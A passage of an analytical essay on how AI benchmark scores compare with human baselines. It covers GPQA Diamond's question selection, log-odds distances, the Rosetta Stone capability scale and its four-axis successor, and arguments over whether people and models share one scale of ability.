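The non-specialists scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing because of how the researchers chose the questions. According to Vals AI, a question got into the Diamond set only if the specialists answered it correctly and at most one of three non-specialists did. If the three non-specialists guessed every time, none would be right on 42% of the questions, exactly one would be right on another 42%, and the rule would remove the remaining 16%. They would then score only 17% on the questions that were kept. The rule must have lowered the real non-specialists' score in the same way, so 21.9% understates how they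 would score on a fresh set of equally hard questions.

The same rule inflated the specialists' 81.2% score, because questions were kept partly on the basis of their answers. OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection, so their 69.7% is the fairer figure.

GPT-4 scored 38.8% in 2023, well above the non-specialists. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 73.3% for o1-preview and 77.3% for o1 that September. Both beat the score of OpenAI's recruits, so OpenAI calls o1 the first model to beat human experts on the test. Stanford HAI says o3 was the first. In December 2024, o3-preview scored 87.7%, passing the original specialists. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%.

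The specialists answered questions in their own fields, so their average is the score of a team, not of one person taking the whole exam. OpenAI's results by subject imply that about 47% of the questions are on chemistry, 43% on physics and 10% on biology. A chemist who scored 81% in chemistry and between 22% and 34% in the other subjects would get 50% to 56% overall. GPT-4o was already at about that level, with 50.6%. But much of o1's later lead came from physics, where it scored 92.8%. It scored 64.7% in chemistry, so it may still have been worse than the chemists in their own field.

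### Distances in log-odds

On GPQA Diamond, specialists score about 59 percentage points higher than non-specialists. On ARC-AGI-1, the gap between the average worker's 64% (with three attempts) and the 98% on ARC Prize's leaderboard is only 34 points. But percentages are a poor measure of distance. A rise from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of the errors, while an equal rise from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths.

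Log-odds correct for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The first rise is 0.4 units and the second is 2.4. A rise of one unit multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 2.7.

| Test | From | To | Points | Log-odds units |
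|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 5% | o3-preview, 75.7% | 71 | 4.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average worker, 64% | Leaderboard's human score, 98% | 34 | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, 38.8% | o3-preview, 87.7% | 49 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Non-specialists, 21.9% | Specialists, 81.2% | 59 | 2.7 |
| OSWorld | Best model of April 2024, 12.2% | Students, 72.4% | 60 | 2.9 |
| SimpleBench | Best model of June 2024, 27.5% | Nine people, 83.7% | 56 | 2.6 |

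The human range on ARC-AGI-1 is wider than the one on GPQA Diamond in log-odds, though much narrower in percentage points. In log-odds, it is also about four-fifths as wide as the jump that took language models from near zero into the range, so people differ a good deal on these puzzles.

The 3.3 units are an imperfect measure of how much individuals differ, however. The two scores come from different puzzles, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treats the 98% as a collective score, although it seems to belong to a single tester. The similar figure for the public puzzles is certainly collective. LeGris and colleagues found that 97.8% of those puzzles were solved within two attempts by at least one worker, but each worker tried only about five. Someone who could solve 90% of the whole set would get all five right 59% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't identify the best solvers.

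This matters because log-odds are very sensitive to small differences in scores near 100%. The range is 1.6 units wide, half the figure in the table, if the best individual would score 90% on the public puzzles, and 4.0 units wide if that person would score 99%. Log-odds are also uncertain for scores near zero. GPT-4o's 5% is five puzzles out of 100, and the step to o3-preview would be 3.7 units if GPT-4o had solved two more puzzles and 4.6 if it had solved two fewer. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds, so the method can't be used on the collective scores for ARC-AGI-2.

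Models improved at roughly similar rates on this scale. They gained about 1.4 units a year on GPQA Diamond between GPT-4 and o3-preview, 1.6 on OSWorld between April 2024 and August 2026, and 1.3 on SimpleBench if its latest score is right. On ARC-AGI-1, they gained about 1.7 a year once they were inside the human range. A unit may not mean the same thing on every test, but the similar rates suggest that much of the difference in crossing times comes from how far models had to go on each test.

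The rises from near zero on the first two ARC tests were much faster. Models gained about 4 units in seven months on ARC-AGI-1 and about 5 in nine months on ARC-AGI-2.

### Four explanations for the delays

Models can seem slow to reach human performance on a test because they are weak at it, either because they lack an ability or because the test has a long time budget. They can also seem slow because the test's makers set an unusual standard, by choosing questions that models fail or using a group's score as the human baseline.

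**Questions that models fail.** AI may have been slow to match humans on some tests because their makers chose questions that models failed. This fits Humanity's Last Exam well, since its makers rejected questions that models at the time could answer. It doesn't explain ARC-AGI-1, where AI stayed below the human range for longer than on any other test in the table. Chollet published that test before GPT-3 existed, so he can't have picked the puzzles because later language models failed them.

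GPQA also aimed for hard questions, but it tested their difficulty on people. A chemistry question that a physicist can't answer with a search engine can still be easy for a model trained on a large amount of chemistry. GPT-4 therefore scored above the non-specialists from the start, which would have been very unlikely if GPQA had removed every question GPT-4 could answer.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed flat for a long time, then rose suddenly when models began to reason at length, as one would expect if earlier models had lacked an essential ability. Reasoning also helped on GPQA Diamond. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, scores rose by 23 points (1.0 units) on GPQA Diamond and 13 points (1.4 units) on ARC-AGI-1. With so few questions, the difference between the two gains in units could be chance. The gap was much larger from o1-preview to o3-preview, when scores rose by about 1.0 unit on GPQA Diamond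 and 2.7 on ARC-AGI-1. But o3-preview had trained on ARC's training puzzles, which may account for part of the extra gain.

Reading clocks may be a clearer example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes ClockBench, a test with 180 clock designs. The best model in March 2026 scored 50.6%, while people scored 90.1%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models. In another study, models trained on 5,000 artificial images of clocks got better at familiar designs but not at photographs of real clocks or designs with distorted dials and thinner hands. More examples were apparently not enough, which suggests a weakness in how models combine what they see.

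By contrast, the best score on SimpleBench rose in six steps over 27 months, none larger than 0.7 units. If models had lacked a single ability, gaining it would more likely have produced one large jump, so they probably improved gradually at several things.

The time a task takes is, on its own, a poor guide to where AI will be slow to match humans. Long time budgets do fit the results on RE-Bench, where agents in 2024 outscored humans when given two hours and trailed them when given 32. But AI took years longer to reach human scores on ARC-AGI-1 than on GPQA, even though the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles took people less time. Workers in LeGris and colleagues' study spent an average of 6 minutes and 39 seconds on each evaluation puzzle, while non-specialists spent half an hour on a GPQA question.

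Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a test is no longer useful if it is text-only, easy to grade, and made of tasks experts can do within hours. To make a test that AI cannot yet master, test-makers could use longer tasks, images, work that needs a human judge, or problems no person has solved. In one informal trial, Epoch AI's staff labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%. People seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI had no strong human baseline.

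**Group and individual standards.** Comparing AI with a group rather than an individual can delay a crossing, but it doesn't always, and it doesn't explain every slow one. On Humanity's Last Exam, AI probably passed the best individual in about a year but is still far below the question writers as a group. Models also took about two years to reach the human score on OSWorld, even though it is an average of individual scores. On GPQA Diamond, two groups of specialists divided the questions by field, and AI passed both groups' averages within 13 months of the test's release.

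### Below the range or inside it

During most of the long delays in the table, AI scored below the human range, as on ARC-AGI-1, OSWorld and SimpleBench. Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a test with questions about everyday images, is similar. Stanford HAI dates the test to 2019 and reports that no system matched the human score of 85 until July 2024. Such delays don't measure how much people differ.

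The kind of test largely determines whether AI is slow to reach the human range or slow to move through it. On a test that ordinary people find easy, the average person scores near the top, so AI has to climb most of the scale before it enters the human range, and little room is left to measure differences between people. On a specialist exam, an ordinary adult can only guess, so even a mediocre model starts inside the range.

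AI has probably spent the longest inside the range on RE-Bench, at least two and a quarter years. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 13 months on GPQA Diamond, because the two have different starting points and standards. The RE-Bench period starts with a model released before the test and ends only when AI beats the best expert. When both benchmarks are measured from a version of GPT-4 to the average expert, the times differ by only a few months. AI took 18 to 21 months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to pass the average specialist on GPQA Diamond, and 22 to 24 months from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to reach the level of the average expert on RE-Bench.

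The upper part of the range is harder to study because it requires a score for the best person, which most benchmarks lack. MMMU, a test of college-level questions that combine text with images, has one. Stanford HAI gives a middling human expert 82.6% and the best one 88.6%, which are 0.5 units apart. In the results it charts, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was just below the middling expert with 81.5%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 87.5% in November, and by February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was within 0.4 points of the best expert. AI covered nearly all of the distance between the middling expert and the best one in about six months.

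AI may still be within the human range on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3, OSWorld and SimpleBench, but it entered that range no more than a year ago, too recently for the crossings to count as slow.

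## Whether people and models fit on one scale of ability

Version (b) of the narrow-range claim, that people differ little in general ability, depends on the single-scale view, the assumption that one measure of general ability can rank both people and models. That measure has to work across tests, but a log-odds unit may mean different things on different tests.

The best-known scale of ability covers only AI models and predicts their scores fairly well. When researchers added people, they had to leave out most of the tests that people find easy and models find hard.

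### How the Rosetta Stone method works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If α is 1, C − D is the log-odds of the score.

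Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. It scores 12% on the hard test, which is log-odds of about −2, so that test has a difficulty of 2. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its ability is 2. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy test. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest.

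The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would move the zero but leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

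One number describes models quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. But Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves recognising countries from images. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, and say they chose it for simplicity.

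Epoch AI now runs an index based on the method, with 41 benchmarks. According to a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index had no human baseline at the time.

### Adding groups of people

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab released *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, for which it collected published human scores and entered each group of people as if it were another model.

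| Group | Ability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet by March 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

Skilled generalists are educated people working outside their own field, such as the non-specialists who took GPQA. On this scale they score just below Claude 3 Opus, while domain experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

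Taken at face value, these figures count against (b). The average person and the top performer are 3.98 units apart, almost four times the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the original scale. The domain expert is halfway between them, 1.99 units from each. If the forecast is right, AI will have taken about five years to get from the average person's level to the top performer's.

The forecast has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but it assumes rapid progress. The new data changed the ability estimates slightly, so GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, has an ability of 2.81. Reaching 4.53 by October 2027 would require gains of about 0.8 units a year from GPT-5's release. Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.69 a year after April 2024 and a longer-term rate of 0.55. Ability would reach 4.53 in early 2028 at the first rate and in the autumn of 2028 at the second.

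The human data are a bigger problem, because most groups have only two to four data points, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. The lab estimated the top performer's ability from two scores of 90%, one by the best player on GeoBench and the other by a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on MATH, a set of competition problems. The medallist took problems of every level, but the lab entered the score only for the hardest level, which probably makes the estimate too high.

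The domain experts' scores came from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Experts and top performers had no test in common, so the distance between them depends on how AI models did on these tests. In August 2026, the lab also moved the medallist's score to the domain experts, and moved the 89.8% on MMLU, an estimate by the exam's makers, from the domain experts to top high-school students. With so few scores, such changes could easily make one step much longer than the other.

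### Why the average person ranked above the experts

The lab's main figures leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average person ranks above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This happens because the method estimates a test's difficulty from models' scores. A test that models fail is rated as hard, even if most people find it easy. Suppose SimpleBench has a difficulty of 2.5 and GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. The nine ordinary people who scored 83.7% on SimpleBench would get an ability of 4.1, while the non-specialists who scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond would get 0.7. The second group never took SimpleBench and might have done just as well on it.

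Missing data therefore explain much of the strange ranking. When the lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved above the average person, although the average person's ability was still estimated too high. Giving ordinary people the hard exams would probably rank the groups of people correctly.

It would not correct the order between people and models. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the average worker scored 64%, and 50.6% on GPQA Diamond, where the non-specialists scored 21.9%. Ordinary adults are unlikely to score higher than those non-specialists. As long as the slopes are positive, the formula predicts that whoever has higher ability will score higher on every test. That prediction is wrong for GPQA Diamond if people rank above GPT-4o, and for ARC-AGI-1 if they rank below it.

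The lab avoided this conflict by keeping only tests, mainly technical and scientific ones, on which people and models find roughly the same things difficult. That is a sensible way to build a scale of technical skill, but people and models fit on the scale partly because the lab removed the tests on which they didn't. The distance from 0.55 to 4.53 therefore doesn't measure general ability.

### Four abilities instead of one

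The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), concedes that "one index cannot produce both of these orderings". It gives every model and every group of people four abilities, A₁ to A₄, and every benchmark four weights, w₁ to w₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D)

The score from blind guessing is g, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. A puzzle test can depend mostly on one ability and a science exam on another, so a person can beat a model on the puzzles and lose to it on the exam. The lab named each ability based on the tests that depended on it most.

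| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Expert committees by mid-2027 |
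| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA | Unknown, as only older models have taken the most typical tests | None |

The lab compared the two versions by how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting. Four abilities predicted them better than one, by about 1,000 units of log predictive accuracy with a standard error of 33, and better than three, by about 190. Nearly all the scores belong to models, so this mostly shows that models differ from one another in more than one way. The evidence that people and models differ in kind comes from reversals like GPT-4o's.

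The human positions in the table are much less certain than the need for more than one ability. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, so the lab had to assume that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. That is plausible, but no expert group has a score on the puzzles that define fluid intelligence. The experts' lead in that ability depends largely on this assumption and on a 98% score on ARC-AGI-1, which the lab counts as the skilled generalists' score but which apparently came from one tester.

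Four of the lab's ten runs also placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human group in agentic capabilities.

The result for science is more certain but narrower. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, specialists scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. According to the follow-up, the model scored higher because such tests reward broad recall, which is different from an ability to do science.

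### Distances without a fixed unit

Even where people and models can be ranked in one order, the distances between them depend partly on convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ. Classical IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks over a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145. The S-shaped curve in the Rosetta formula has the same effect.

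Replacing every ability C in the lab's results with e^C, doing the same for the difficulties, and adjusting the curve to match leaves every predicted score exactly the same. But it puts the average person at 1.7, the domain expert at 12.7 and the top performer at 92.8. The step from expert to top performer, which used to equal the step from average person to expert, is now more than seven times as long. Test scores can't show which version is right.

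Time might seem to offer a better unit, because an hour is the same length everywhere. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with an R² of 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This conversion makes little sense for people. It would give the average person a horizon of about five seconds, the domain expert two hours, and the top performer about 3,100 hours. Yet METR's human testers, who are skilled professionals but not world champions, have completed tasks of eight hours or more. The formula describes models, and a person who matches a model on a science exam may be able to work productively for much longer than the model.

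Time also has problems as a measure of models' ability. The essay points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were proportional to time, the step between those two versions would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step in ability. On that reading, an engineer who works ten times as fast as another is only a few steps ahead.

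### Tasks that are hard for both people and models

METR's software tasks provide the best evidence that people and models share an order of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues compared how long skilled people took on about 170 tasks with how often 13 models succeeded at them. The tasks ranged from choosing the right file, which takes a few seconds, to projects lasting many hours. Models usually succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and the logarithm of the human time accounted for about 83% of the variance in the models' average success.

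Different models also tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.73 between any two models' results. The correlation between how long a task takes people and the models' average success on it is stronger, at 0.91, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because averaging over many models removes the differences between individual models.

Part of the 0.73 correlation arises because long tasks are hard for every model. To remove this effect, Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on a task than its length would predict. These differences still had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. Models therefore share strengths and weaknesses that human working time doesn't capture, which is consistent with tasks having a partly different order of difficulty for models than for people.

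A shared order of difficulty can also arise without a shared general ability. Suppose tasks consist of separate steps and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. It will complete about 90% of tasks with 5 steps but only about 36% of tasks with 50. People take longer on the 50-step tasks because there is more to do, so the time they take would predict the model's success even if people and the model did each step in completely different ways.

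The tasks also suit models, because all of them can be done by typing commands and editing text, and most require no images. The single-scale view therefore works well enough to be useful within software. It doesn't extend to every other kind of task, since models failed for years at ARC puzzles that take people minutes.

### The case against a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no amount of data would put people and AI on one scale without arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider an intelligence more general if it achieves a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments.

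To express intelligence as a single number, someone would have to divide all possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no correct way to do either. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible one would give a very different result.

The weights given to different tests can decide whether a person or a model ranks higher. Suppose a person scores 90% on puzzles and 20% on a science exam, while a model scores 10% and 80%. If the two tests count equally, the person wins by 55 to 45. If the exam counts for 60% of the total, the model wins by 52 to 48.

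People expect certain abilities to go together. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly say where the marbles went when a mug was turned upside down. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that follow this human pattern "familiar" and those that don't "strange". They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman skill at some tasks and surprising errors at others. If they are right, AI may never go through a stage of resembling an ordinary person, let alone progress from there to resembling Einstein.

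A high IQ test score may indicate other abilities in a person, but that link was found in humans and need not hold for a language model. A bizarre mistake also doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it in ways that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence.

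The argument is strongest when abilities are weakly correlated. If all abilities rose and fell together, almost any choice of weights would give the same ranking, so it would hardly matter that the choice was arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale loses information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They doubt that the correlations are strong even among people, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divides human intelligence into several more specific capacities. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum is more favourable to a common measure. According to the essay, people's results on a wide variety of mental tests all correlate positively, and so do models' results on benchmarks, but the line that best describes people is a poor match for the one that best describes models.

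The essay's position fits the benchmark evidence better than a complete rejection of scales. People can be ranked roughly against people, and models against models. Some comparisons between different kinds of mind are also safe, because a mind that does better at practically everything ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A person may outrank a mouse in this way for most of the goals people care about. But neither a person nor GPT-4o was better than the other at practically everything, so a single order is hardest to defend in the middle of Yudkowsky's long line.

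### The reply from general intelligence

A defender of the narrow range can accept all of this about benchmarks and still hold (b), by arguing that benchmarks measure particular skills whereas (b) is about general intelligence. On this view, gaps that come from practice or study, such as those in Putnam competition scores, don't show that one brain is much more powerful than another. Slow AI progress through the human range on chess or RE-Bench would then show only how far training can take people.

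The evidence supports the reply. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab itself warns that a model that scores as well as an expert may be unable to do the expert's job, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around a similar distinction between having a skill and being able to learn one.

But accepting the reply also means giving up the evidence for a narrow range. If slow crossings in chess and Go are weak evidence about general intelligence, so are the fast ones on ImageNet and GPQA Diamond. Anyone defending a narrow range needs another measure, and IQ won't work because its units come from the spread of human scores. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, but that doesn't show whether the distance is large or small compared with that between a person and a chimpanzee.

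Defending (b) this way also weakens its link to (a), the forecast that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to expert performance on almost any task. If people with similar general intelligence can perform very differently on particular tasks, a narrow range of general intelligence is a poor guide to how long AI will take to make that progress. An ordinary person and a great mathematician might have nearly the same general intelligence, and an AI system could still need years to go from the ordinary person's level in mathematics to the mathematician's.

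### What could test the claim

The most useful new evidence would be scores from the same people on many different tests. In its March post, the lab asks for standardised human baselines across levels of difficulty. Several hundred adults, including specialists in various fields, could answer a sample of questions from GPQA Diamond, SimpleBench, the ARC puzzles and a dozen other tests. Researchers could then fit a single scale to half the tests and see how well it predicts each person's and each model's results on the rest.

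This would test the order without assuming anything about distances. If people and models fit on one scale, a model that beats a given person on some of the tests should rarely lose to that person on the others, except by chance. Frequent reversals would count against a single scale, and (b) would then need a separate version for each kind of ability.

Measuring the width of the range is harder. Counting the models released between the average person's level and the best person's wouldn't work, because a company can release the same improvement in one model or spread it over ten. The number of attempts needed to learn a new task is a better candidate, since it has a true zero and lets researchers compare learning instead of past training. People and models would start with the same information about an unfamiliar game, and researchers would record how many attempts each needed to reach a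 set standard.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test, but a study of the human range would also have to include the people who never finish, give everyone the same games, and give models access to their earlier moves.

Such a study would still have to choose its tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that the choice is arbitrary. Researchers could partly answer this by publishing the task list in advance and repeating the analysis with many different weightings of the tasks. (b) would have its first direct support if the best learners needed nearly as many attempts as ordinary learners under almost all the weightings. If the result changed with the weighting, the human range would have no single width.
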